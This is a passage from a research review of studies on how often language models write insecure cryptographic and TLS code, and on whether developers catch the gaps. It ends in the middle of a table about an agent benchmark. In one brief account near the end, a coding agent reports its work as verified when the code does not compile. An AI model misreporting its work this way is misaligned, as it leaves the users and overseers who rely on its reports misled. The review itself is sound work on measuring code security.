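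The researchers collected 30 answers to each task. Of the 1,440 answers, 1,057 contained a program that compiled, and 946 of those programs used the intended library. For cryptography and TLS, they ran CryptoGuard, a static analysis tool for Java, then read the programs to remove false alarms and look for faults the tool had missed. About 68% of the programs contained at least one misuse, and for 23 of the tasks every program did.

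Thirty-six of the tasks used Java's own libraries for cryptography and TLS, with three tasks for each of 12 jobs:

| Job | Programs checked | Share with misuse | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt with a shared key | 89 | 100% | ECB mode |
| Encrypt in CBC mode | 86 | 91% | Constant or predictable key |
| Encrypt with a public key | 85 | 24% | Key too short |
| Sign a message | 83 | 55% | Key too short |
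| Hash data | 86 | 19% | Broken hash function, such as MD5 |
| Compute a MAC | 88 | 95% | Constant or predictable key |
| Derive a key from a password | 69 | 86% | Constant or predictable salt |
| Store a key or certificate in a protected file | 59 | 100% | Password written in the code |
| Generate random numbers | 87 | 3% | Predictable seed |
| Open a TLS connection | 76 | 100% | No hostname check |
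| Verify a hostname | 45 | 51% | Accepting every name |
| Validate a certificate | 27 | 100% | Improper validation, mostly accepting every certificate |

Human programmers had made several of the same mistakes. Many Android developers had used ECB mode because it was Java's default, and GPT-4 did too. Some of the certificate programs contained the empty TrustManager that was common on Stack Overflow. Java's basic TLS socket doesn't compare the server's name with its certificate unless the program enables that check, and none of the 76 programs did.

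Many of the other faults were hardcoded secrets. A program that computes a MAC needs a key to run, and when the request didn't include a source for the key, GPT-4 usually made one up. A developer who reads the program may recognize the key as a placeholder and replace it. Mousavi and colleagues counted these programs as misuse. They also ignored the explanations GPT-4 wrote beside its code, which sometimes recommended a safer choice, such as SHA-256 instead of MD5, because they argued that hurried developers copy the code and skip the explanation. That is plausible given how people used Stack Overflow, but the 68% misuse rate still applies only to the code, not the whole answer.

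The other 12 tasks covered logging in through Google, fingerprint checks and tests that an Android app or phone is genuine. Every program that the researchers checked in this group contained misuse. Logging in through Google has several requirements, and failing any one of them counted as misuse.

The researchers excluded programs that used the wrong library, which affects some rows of the table more than others. They put two programs in this group for drawing random numbers from an ordinary generator, a mistake that makes keys predictable. Counting those two would raise the figure for random numbers from 3% to nearly 6%. For certificates, the researchers excluded 39 of the 66 programs that compiled because they didn't use the expected interface. Some of those 39 may have been safe, since Java's ordinary web connections check certificates by default.

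Mousavi and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with human programmers. GPT-4's misuse rate for Java's cryptographic library was 62%. An earlier study of more than two thousand Java projects on GitHub had found that the average project used the library 3.9 times and misused it 2.5 times, or 64%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first counts programs and the second counts individual uses, but their similarity suggests that GPT-4 learned to misuse the library from code like this.

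### Newer models on the same tasks

Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, repeated the 36 cryptography and TLS tasks with two newer models, an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. Each model again wrote 30 programs per task. The study tried various kinds of security guidance, but the results below come from a plain request with none. The GPT-4 column adds up the earlier results for the same 36 tasks.

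| | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs requested | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Compiled and used the intended library | 880 | 973 | 1,019 |
| Share of those with misuse | 66% | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Share of all requests that gave a program with no detected misuse | 28% | 37.4% | 59.8% |

In the last row, GPT-5.5 did about twice as well as GPT-4. The two studies used different reviewers and slightly different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but a difference that large is probably real.

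The improvement was uneven. In public-key encryption and signatures, GPT-4's only fault was using keys that were too short, often because it followed outdated advice. Neither newer model made a detected mistake in those tasks, and GPT-5.5 made none with random numbers either. Misuse by GPT-5.5 was still substantial when it derived keys from passwords, stored keys or opened TLS connections. Lu and colleagues suggest that these tasks are difficult because the request leaves several security decisions unstated. Deriving a key from a password, for instance, requires decisions about the salt, the iteration count and how to handle the password. A newer model may well be able to state the current advice on all three and still leave one out of its code.

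For six of the 12 tasks, every Llama 3.3 program that counted as valid contained misuse: encryption with a shared key, MACs, key derivation, TLS connections, hostname verification and certificate validation. None of its valid programs for public-key encryption or signatures did. The model's 58.5% misuse rate therefore depends largely on the choice of tasks, and would have been much lower with more signature tasks and fewer TLS connection tasks.

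The researchers had also switched off GPT-5.5's ability to reason at length before answering, and the model wrote each program in a single pass, without seeing compiler errors, running anything or revising. The 36.6% is thus a rate for first drafts, while developers who use the model inside a coding agent would usually get a later draft. The results don't show whether reasoning or revision would have lowered the rate.

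The request may also have raised the misuse rate by asking for one complete program with a main function "to test". A test program for password-based keys needs a sample password, and the easiest way to supply one is to hard-code it, which counts as misuse. One author did all the manual review, so it is unknown how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

Neither study ran the programs. Both studies counted a program as working if it compiled and used the intended library, so some of the programs they counted may have been unable to decrypt messages they had encrypted.

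### An AI judge with 58 labels

CIPHER, a benchmark that Manolov and colleagues published in February 2026, covers a wider range of tasks and defines a flaw much more broadly. Each of its 150 Python tasks comes in three versions. The neutral version gives no security advice but asks for "production-ready" code, so a hard-coded key is harder to excuse than it would be in a test program. Seven models each wrote five programs for every version of every task, and the table gives the share of neutral programs with at least one detected flaw.

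| Model | Share with at least one flaw |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% |

Surprisingly, a small model has the lowest rate, and one that is far better at programming has the highest, possibly because stronger models write longer programs with more features, which gives a reviewer more to object to. CIPHER counts a program as flawed if it has at least one flaw, whatever its length, and doesn't check whether the program works, so a short program that does very little can score well. The table is therefore a poor guide to which model a developer should choose.

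Another language model, GPT-4o, reviewed the programs. It received only the code, with numbered lines, and a list of 58 types of flaw. It had to cite the lines that showed each flaw it reported, and it had instructions to ignore comments and reassuring names such as "secure_key". GPT-4o judged every program several times, and the majority verdict counted. Leaving out an essential step, such as authentication, counted as a flaw unless the prompt had assigned that step to another part of the system.

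Manolov and colleagues then checked 210 of the judged programs by hand. Experts confirmed about 87% of the flaws that GPT-4o reported, and GPT-4o found about 85% of the flaws that the experts recognised. If these rates hold for whole programs, false alarms and missed flaws nearly cancel out, and the average for neutral prompts would be about 76% instead of the reported 74.2%. The sample was small, though. The paper gives it as 9.33% of the judged programs, but that is its share of one model's 2,250 programs. It is 1.3% of the 15,750 programs that all seven models wrote. GPT-4o is also related to two of the models it judged, and Manolov and colleagues acknowledge that it might share those models' blind spots.

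The audit tested whether GPT-4o applied the 58 labels correctly, and not whether an attacker could use what the labels describe. Many of them plainly matter, such as reused nonces and disabled certificate checks. Others are more remote:

- "Inflexible signature algorithm" covers a program that fixes its signature algorithm in a way that would make it hard to replace later. The algorithm may be perfectly sound today.
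- "Entropy pool depletion" covers code that might use up the operating system's supply of randomness and have to wait for more. The immediate effect is a delay.
- "Password memory leak" covers a program that keeps a password in memory for longer than necessary. An attacker needs access to that memory, for example through a crash report. Python offers no dependable way to erase a piece of text from memory, so a strict judge could apply this label to almost any Python program that handles passwords.

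The audit found only one recurring error, which was harmless. GPT-4o objected to functions that offered stronger hash algorithms as well as the requested one.

The remote labels probably don't account for most of the total, since the most common findings were authentication failures and mishandled keys and initialization vectors. But the published rates count all 58 types equally, so a rate of 90% doesn't mean an attacker could break 90% of the programs.

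### Rust programs and the "57% vulnerable" figure

Elsayed and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder a task that looks easier: writing Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt with AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, both authenticated encryption schemes. Every prompt named the scheme and the library, so a model that followed the prompt couldn't use ECB or omit the MAC.

The researchers used four prompts, some of which included security advice, and collected ten programs for each combination of model, scheme and prompt. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. The largest group of errors, 41%, were calls to functions that the researchers classed as non-existent, and most of the rest came from Rust's strict type rules. One of their examples of a non-existent function is `generate_nonce()`, but their security prompt recommends a function of that name and at least one program that compiled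 used it. Some of these calls may therefore have failed because of missing imports.

A program that doesn't compile can't be run, so it isn't a security risk. The researchers used an analyser they had written to check the 56 programs that did compile for faults. It flagged 32 of them, so the paper reports that 57% of the compiled programs were vulnerable.

All 32 had the same fault. They called `unwrap()` or a similar function on the result of a cryptographic operation. In Rust, an operation that can fail returns either a value or an error, and `unwrap()` takes the value or stops the program if there is an error. A program that decrypts a forged message this way rejects it and halts, and the message stays secret. The fault would matter on a server, where an attacker might be able to shut down the service by sending a garbled message, but not in a short demonstration that decrypts only what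 it has just encrypted.

Two of the 32 programs also had critical flaws, the reused nonce and the hard-coded key described earlier.

| Faults counted | Share of the 56 programs that compiled | Share of all 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault | 57% | 13% |
| Critical flaws only | 3.6% | 0.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 3.6% rate runs from 1% to 12%, and even that may be too narrow. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give much the same answer each time, so ten answers to one prompt carry less information than ten independent attempts. The low rate also depends on the prompts, which already specified whether to use authenticated or unauthenticated encryption, a choice many programs in the other studies got wrong.

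### Requests from real users

All these tasks came from researchers, whereas Khanmohammadi and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. ChatGPT wrote code in about 83,000 of them, and roughly three quarters of those used versions of GPT-3.5, so the results mostly describe a model that is now very old.

Cryptography was rare in these conversations. Only 264 had code with hash functions in the languages the researchers checked. A misuse rate of 70% for cryptographic tasks is therefore very weak evidence about model-written code in general, most of which involves no cryptography.

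Of those 264 conversations, 54 contained at least one suspected weakness, mostly the outdated hash function MD5. The share was much lower for random numbers, at about 0.6% (the 17 weak generators in 3,032 conversations). The researchers took this as a sign that ChatGPT handled randomness better than other security matters.

The 0.6% is less reassuring than it seems, because most programs that use random numbers don't need unpredictable ones. The rate at which ChatGPT chose the wrong generator should be calculated only among programs that needed a secure one, and the study doesn't report how many did.

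The detector may also have missed cases. The researchers used OpenGrep, which searches code for predefined patterns. It had one random-number pattern for each of three languages and three for Python. They reviewed the matches by hand, which removes false alarms but can't find weak generators that matched no pattern. For example, a line of Python that picks a random six-digit number looks the same whether the number is a game score or a password reset code. A pattern that ignores the line to avoid false alarms about games will also miss the password reset.

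Simple patterns are also poor at detecting faults that depend on how values move through a program. They would probably miss a key made by hashing a counter, or a nonce that comes from a secure generator but is used for two messages. The researchers analysed each piece of code separately, so they would also have missed faults that appeared only when a user combined two pieces from the same conversation.

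The difference between languages points to the same problem. Java had 15 cases in 150 pieces of code with random numbers, while Python had two in 2,810. It's hard to believe that ChatGPT was more than a hundred times as likely to make the mistake in Java. People may have used Python more for games and data analysis, or the Java pattern may have been better at catching the mistake.

For hash functions, the patterns may instead overcount misuse. MD5 is a bad choice for signatures but harmless for finding accidental duplicates in a photo collection. A pattern that matches the name "MD5" flags both uses, so the 54 conversations probably include some with nothing wrong.

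### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

As developers moved from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT, two studies compared the security of code from each. Both studies used GPT-3.5 and are now mainly of historical interest.

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, asked ChatGPT questions from the collection of Java answers that Chen and colleagues had labelled in 2019. They kept the 108 pairs in which both the human's code and ChatGPT's compiled, then checked both versions with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool.

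| | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in total | 248 | 302 |
| Pieces of code with at least one fault | 87 | 83 |
| Passwords or keys written in the code | 36 | 20 |
| Mishandled seeds for random generators | 0 | 16 |

ChatGPT does modestly better in the first row, and the paper's abstract leads with this result. The difference is statistically significant only if each fault counts as a separate observation, but faults come in clusters, with 24 in one piece of Stack Overflow code. The researchers found no significant difference when they compared each piece of code with its partner. The small gap in the second row, which favours Stack Overflow, could also easily be due to chance. CodeQL's list included general quality problems, such as failing to close a file, so neither total counts only security faults.

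Only a quarter of the distinct faults appeared in both the Stack Overflow answers and ChatGPT's code, so ChatGPT was evidently not just reproducing those answers. A developer who switched from one source to the other would have avoided some faults but introduced others.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2024), in *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, read 400 Stack Overflow posts about encryption in Java and found security violations in 82% of them. They then chose 100 posts that had an accepted answer and at least one violation, and pasted the questions into ChatGPT word for word. Only three of ChatGPT's answers were free of violations.

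The 97% failure rate depends heavily on this design. People who ask for help on Stack Overflow usually include the code that isn't working, and every post in the sample had a flaw in the question or its accepted answer. ChatGPT mostly fixed what the user had asked about and left the insecure parts unchanged. The experiment therefore measured how often GPT-3.5 corrected someone else's security mistake without being asked. That is useful to know because people do paste in broken code, but it doesn't show how often the model makes such mistakes when it writes code from scratch.

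Human experts rarely corrected the mistakes either. Of the 400 posts, 209 had both a violation and an accepted answer, but only 17 of those accepted answers fixed a problem or warned about it. Firouzi and Ghafari judged 67 of ChatGPT's 100 answers to be about as good as the accepted answer at solving the user's problem.

### Why the rates differ

Whether a program counts as misusing a cryptographic API can depend on how a study defines misuse. One example is a program that encrypts with AES in CBC mode, using a random key and a fresh random initialization vector, but has no MAC. The studies' published rules would treat it as follows.

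| Rules | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The six rules for Android apps by Egele and colleagues | No violation |
| Mousavi and colleagues, Lu and colleagues | No misuse |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Violation, because they count all use of CBC |
| CIPHER | Flaw, because authentication is missing |
| WildCode's patterns for Python | Suspected weakness |

CIPHER's rule seems the best of these for most purposes. Mousavi and colleagues' rules are too lenient on this point, so their 68% doesn't count programs whose only fault was being unable to detect tampering. A ban on CBC is too strict, since CBC with a properly used MAC is secure. In the study that used this ban, 32 of ChatGPT's 100 answers still broke a rule after several rounds of prompting for safer code, and in 30 of them the remaining problem was CBC.

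The choice of tasks affects misuse rates just as strongly. Mousavi and colleagues wrote tasks that left room for mistakes, and CIPHER included a task only if a small edit could make its solution insecure. These are sensible ways to build a test, but they produce higher rates than a random sample of users' requests would. Wording also matters. The Rust prompts prevented one common mistake by naming an authenticated scheme.

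The number of faults found also depends on the detector. CryptoGuard found only 49% of the misuses in one collection of known cases, so Mousavi and colleagues also read the programs themselves. With the tool alone, they might have reported a much lower rate. On the 56 Rust programs, CodeQL found no real faults, while the researchers' own analyser flagged 32.

Finally, studies differ in how they treat programs that don't work. In the GPT-4 study, the certificate tasks had 90 answers, of which 66 compiled and 27 used the expected interface. All 27 contained misuse, so the misuse rate was 100% among those programs, but the researchers detected misuse in only 30% of all answers.

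The misuse rate among working programs is closer to the rate in code that reaches users, since someone whose program won't compile will usually ask for another. But it can mislead when comparing models, because a model that fails at the harder tasks may have a lower misuse rate as a result. In the Rust study, for example, DeepSeek Coder had no critical flaws, but none of its ChaCha20-Poly1305 programs compiled, and both of the study's critical flaws were in programs for that scheme.

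## Do developers notice that security is missing?

The misuse rates in those studies are for code as a model first wrote it. In ordinary use, a person sees the code before it is used and could reject a program without a MAC or ask for a better one. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether people do this. Participants could usually tell when code didn't work, but most didn't notice when it lacked security.

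### The first experiment with an assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Two thirds were undergraduates, and 15% wrote code for a living. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the internet, and the instructions described the tasks as "security-related".

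The assistant was codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT that was weak by today's standards. When participants wanted C code, it often gave them JavaScript or Go.

Two researchers graded every answer separately for function and security. An answer was "secure" if it had no security mistakes. A middle grade, "partially secure", covered faults such as encryption without a MAC or a signature made with poor random numbers. They dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague. The table leaves out partially secure answers and those the researchers couldn't grade.

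| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Format a number (in C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

In the encryption task, 22 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote a program that worked for messages of any length, and 12 of those 22 programs were insecure. Without the assistant, 11 of 14 people wrote a working program, and only one of the 11 was insecure. Some people with the assistant submitted substitution ciphers, which swap each letter for another and can be broken by a hobbyist. One participant received code that used an authenticated encryption mode and computed the authentication tag but never returned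 it. The participant assumed the tag wasn't needed and submitted the program, which encrypted correctly.

For signing, the assistant tended to choose libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant added a missing import, wrote correctness tests, saw them pass, and submitted the insecure answer.

Perry and colleagues conclude that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. The evidence for this is limited because the control group had only 14 people, so one or two answers can decide a comparison. The paper's text gives the share who wrote database code open to SQL injection as 7% of the control group and 36% of the assisted group, and calls the difference significant. Its detailed results put the control group's share at 21%, which is three people instead of one and would make the difference not significant. A regression that allowed for programming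 experience and security training gave a p-value of 0.056 for all tasks together, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and no single task met the stricter threshold the researchers had set for multiple comparisons. Still, the gap in the encryption task is large, and the assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Within the assisted group, those who trusted the assistant most did worst. In the file task, the average trust rating was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among people with secure ones. The gap was even wider in the signing task, but only one person with the assistant signed securely, so the figure for secure answers there is a single person's rating.

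### A larger study of C code

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C* (2022). They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. A faster but weaker version of Codex suggested code to half of the students as they typed. Three researchers then reviewed all the functions together for security weaknesses.

The researchers tested whether the assisted students' rate of severe weaknesses per line was more than 10% higher than the other students' rate. They could rule that out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that also passed the tests was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The assisted students' average rate was lower for both sets of functions.

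The difference in tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. The weaknesses in *Lost at C* were mainly memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using a pointer without checking that it points to anything. None of the functions had to encrypt anything or verify a signature. The one C task in the earlier experiment also gave mixed results, so the two studies roughly agree where they overlap.

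The result also depends on the measure, because assisted students wrote longer programs, which lowers a rate per line. Severe weaknesses were slightly more common in their code when counted per function, at 2.21 against 2.09 for the other students. They also relied on the model less than the people in the first experiment could. Its suggestions were short, and students wrote about 60% of the assisted group's code themselves. Sandoval and colleagues traced 63% of the weaknesses in that code to the students and 36% to the model, so lines from either source were about equally likely to be faulty. The study is decent evidence that early autocompletion didn't make students' memory errors much more common, but it provides very little evidence about missing authentication or predictable keys.

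### Passwords, with and without a request for security

People also leave security out when they work without AI. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, asked 20 computer science students to spend up to eight hours each writing the registration and login code for a social network. The researchers told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for programs.

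All ten students who were given no instructions about security stored the passwords as plain text. Half of them had a framework with a ready-made function for secure storage, but the function only helps programmers who think of using it. Of the five students who were told to store passwords securely but had a framework without such a function, three hashed the passwords, and one of them met the common industry standard.

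Lack of knowledge was only part of the reason. Naiakshina and colleagues found that some students understood password security well but didn't apply it. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports that several said they would have applied it for a real product. The researchers therefore hired freelance programmers for a similar task. Significantly fewer freelancers stored passwords securely when they weren't asked to than when they were, and a later study that included company developers confirmed the pattern. In a separate experiment by Acar's team, 145 of 307 GitHub users failed to store login details securely even though the task asked them to.

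Like the students, language models tend to leave out what the request doesn't mention, but no experiment here gave people and models the same request. The students could explain that they had taken the task for an exercise, whereas CIPHER asked its models for "production-ready" code and still found plenty of flaws. Current models may well do better than the students did at password hashing. In the login study by Singh and colleagues, only one of the five assistants hashed passwords poorly under the plain prompt.

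### The password task with ChatGPT

*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the password experiment with 21 students, this time instructing them to use an AI tool.

| Instruction | Students | Working programs | Programs that hashed the passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Use an AI tool | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Store passwords securely | 6 | 1 | 1 |
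| Both | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The groups are tiny, and nobody in the first group stored a password, so the table can't show what uninstructed students would have done with a working program. The screen recordings are more informative. One student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and the answer recommended bcrypt, a good password hash, among several suggestions for making the program work. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt and later said in an interview that they hadn't thought about security.

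Another student, who had been asked to store passwords securely, also received a sound example that used bcrypt. The library wouldn't import, so the student told ChatGPT they couldn't add libraries and asked how to hash a password without one. ChatGPT replied with a plain, unsalted SHA-256 hash. The code ran, and the student kept it.

Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust AI tools' suggestions about security. Yet only two checked each piece of generated code before using it, and most pasted in at least some code unchecked.

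The team then hired 80 freelancers for the same task, 20 for each instruction. Asking for security significantly improved the scores, and also telling people to use AI didn't weaken the effect. Anyone whose program left passwords in plain text had to try again with an explicit request for security. Even then, eight of the 80 final programs only encoded the passwords in Base64, which anyone can reverse without a key.

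### Freelancers with Gemini and Copilot

A larger trial found that an assistant may help with a well-known security property and do little for others. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built a small Python web application with accounts and a list of links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. All participants were asked to pay attention to security. The table covers the 138 programs that worked.

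| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (one user's text can run as code in another's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Of these four flaws and a fifth, poor input checking, the three groups avoided an average of 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26. The differences were not statistically significant. The improvement in password storage is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the fact that four other flaws were also tested. But nearly every program in all three groups lacked protection against forged requests.

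Participants with more years of programming experience tended to score better. Those who reported security experience scored slightly lower on average than those who reported none, though Jost and colleagues defined security experience loosely enough that a single course counted. Some experienced participants described checking Gemini's output themselves, while one with less knowledge admitted they could not tell whether the code was insecure.

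The best recent evidence on cryptographic libraries comes from *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026). Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, who also gave GPT-4 the 48 Java tasks, hired 44 professional developers and told them that their code would be assessed for security. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without any AI. The tasks were to open a TLS connection and to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which grants a program access without giving it the user's password.

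Copilot helped developers produce working code. For the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without it. Everyone completed the TLS task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. But none of the 44 TLS programs checked the server's name against its certificate, a check that was also missing from all of GPT-4's TLS programs. No Gmail program was fully secure either, though the reviewers judged those against a demanding list of requirements.

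Each developer then rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". They disagreed in only 11 of the 88 ratings. The assistant made no overall difference to their confidence:

| Agreed that their solution was secure | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| TLS task | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Gmail task | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Both | 31 of 44 | 31 of 44 |

These developers were overconfident with or without an assistant, which doesn't support the earlier finding that an assistant makes people overconfident. The newer result doesn't refute the older one, because the two experiments differ in tasks, participants and tools. But anyone who cites the older result as a general fact about AI assistants should also mention the newer one.

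The prompts help explain the confidence. Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review a working Gmail program for security. Copilot's recommendations included encrypting the stored access credentials, but the developer submitted the program unchanged.

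### Planted flaws and coding agents

Two experiments deliberately gave developers bad advice. In a laboratory study of 30 professionals by Oh and colleagues, those with a manipulated code generator were more likely to write insecure code, according to Jost and colleagues. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelancers a password task with insecure AI assistance to test whether warnings and written guidelines would protect them. Yardim and colleagues cite work with manipulated ChatGPT answers as evidence that misplaced trust harms security.

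In all these experiments, people asked for short pieces of code and assembled the program themselves. A developer using a coding agent may receive changes to dozens of files at once. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work, and reports that developers review a declining share of the changes.

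Evidence about what users of agents check comes mostly from their own accounts. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) examined 101 blog posts, forum discussions and similar sources by or about vibe coders, many of whom skipped testing, trusted the output uncritically or asked the AI to check its own work. People who write about their habits online may not be typical. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) followed up by comparing users with different amounts of programming experience. All groups were aware of the code's limitations, but their ability to address them depended on experience. Neither study measured how often users catch a missing check in an agent's work.

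### What acceptance is evidence of

Companies that sell coding assistants can easily count how often users accept a suggestion. GitHub compared these counts with a survey of 2,047 early Copilot users and, according to Sandoval and colleagues, found that the number of accepted suggestions was the best indicator of how productive users felt. Acceptance is therefore reasonable evidence that the code was useful to the user.

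A user's approval is poor evidence that code is secure. Even passing a test suite, which is a stricter check, was not a sign of better security in *Lost at C*. The assisted students' functions had an average of 2.21 severe weaknesses if they compiled and 2.24 if they also passed the tests. Many of these weaknesses were missing pointer checks, which few students would think to add, but a user wouldn't find them by running the code either. Another common error was to keep using memory that the program might already have released. For 17 of the 24 assisted students whose final programs contained this error, it first appeared in one of the model's suggestions.

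How people edit a suggestion before accepting it may be more informative. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. The model was so weak that a secure answer usually required a knowledgeable person to rewrite the code. A current model may write a secure version at the first attempt, and heavy editing would then no longer be a good sign.

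The newer studies used older tools than their publication dates suggest. The password experiments published in 2026 took place in 2023 and 2024, and the Copilot study used GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since replaced. People's habits probably change more slowly than the tools do, so the lack of checking is more likely to persist than any particular rate of flaws. Researchers most need to retest how an assistant affects confidence, because the two experiments that measured this disagree. Perry and colleagues published their interface and anonymized data, so another team could give the same encryption and signing tasks to people using a current agent.

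## How secure is code from agents that test their own work?

Developers who use a coding agent usually have it test the code as well as write it. The agent's software gives a language model the request and tools for tasks such as opening files and running commands. When the model calls a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. An agent can therefore search a large project, write a function, compile it, read the error message, fix the mistake and rerun its tests, repeating these steps dozens of times before it reports that it has finished.

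Agents that test their own code correct many ordinary faults, because these cause error messages or failed tests. They are much less likely to catch a missing security requirement that the request never mentioned, since an agent that overlooks the requirement in its program will usually overlook it in its tests too. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have measured how often this happens by giving models requests that describe only what the software should do, then attacking the resulting programs.

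### 450 requests that don't mention security

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LSCBench, a benchmark built from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. Of these, 115 were publicly known, and security experts drew the other 35 from their own companies' Java programs. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the affected code from its project and described in detail what the missing code should do, without mentioning security. They made three versions for each vulnerability, removing the affected functions, the whole files, or a larger part of the project that was usually under 8,000 lines. This produced 450 tasks in seven programming languages.

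The agent had to write the missing code. It could compile and test its work for up to 500 turns, but it had no internet access and never saw the researchers' tests. One set of these tests then checked whether the program worked, and another attacked it while it ran. Six models each tried every task once.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs | Vulnerabilities avoided at all three sizes |
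|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Kimi-K3 wrote working code most often and secure code least often, so a developer who chose a model by its functional score would have picked the worst one for security. Fable 5 ranked first for security, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol means very little because it was only two tasks out of 450, and Anthropic's content filters had blocked some of Fable 5's attempts.

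Several of the benchmark's authors belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and the descriptions. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave it an advantage, since it ranked in the middle. It could still have gained a little from reading descriptions in its own style, but a small advantage for one model would not explain why all six left most vulnerabilities in place.

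### An import service with 33 passing checks

One task came from a Java platform that stores settings for other programs. Users can export their settings as a ZIP archive of files in YAML, a common text format, and import such an archive. The researchers removed the source file that handled these exports and imports and supplied a 208-line description of it. The description required the program to read each entry as YAML but left the method to the programmer.

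Kimi-K3 read the description and eleven other files, then wrote a 207-line replacement. The project's usual build tool failed because it needed the internet, so the agent found copies of the required libraries on the machine and compiled the whole project another way. It then wrote and ran 27 checks and found that the program reported success after importing nothing from a corrupt archive, although the description called for an error. The agent changed how the program opened archives, added six more checks, and submitted the work once all 33 passed. This took 27 turns and about 19 minutes.

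The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. The YAML library lets a file specify what type of object the program creates from it. By default, the library accepts any type, including some that write files or open network connections as soon as the program creates them. Anyone who could upload an archive could therefore make the server write files or open connections. The library's restricted mode, SafeConstructor, refuses to create such objects. Ordinary settings load the same way in either mode, so the functional tests could not show which one the program used.

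Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the restricted mode and passed every test. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM 5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version didn't compile because it called a method that doesn't exist. The agent had attributed the failed build to the missing internet connection, reread its file, and reported the work as verified.

Kimi-K3 had tested its program more carefully than many people would. But the description mentioned only accidental damage to archives, not archives made to cause harm, and the agent didn't test for harmful ones either. More work of this kind doesn't seem to help much. Fable 5 used the fewest turns per task, and three models that used about twice as many wrote secure code less often. For most models, secure and vulnerable programs took about the same number of turns on tasks of the same size.

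### Rules that the request leaves out

Wu and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into eight families. The percentages below combine all six models.

| Family | What the program has to do | Vulnerabilities | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory reserved for each piece of data | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
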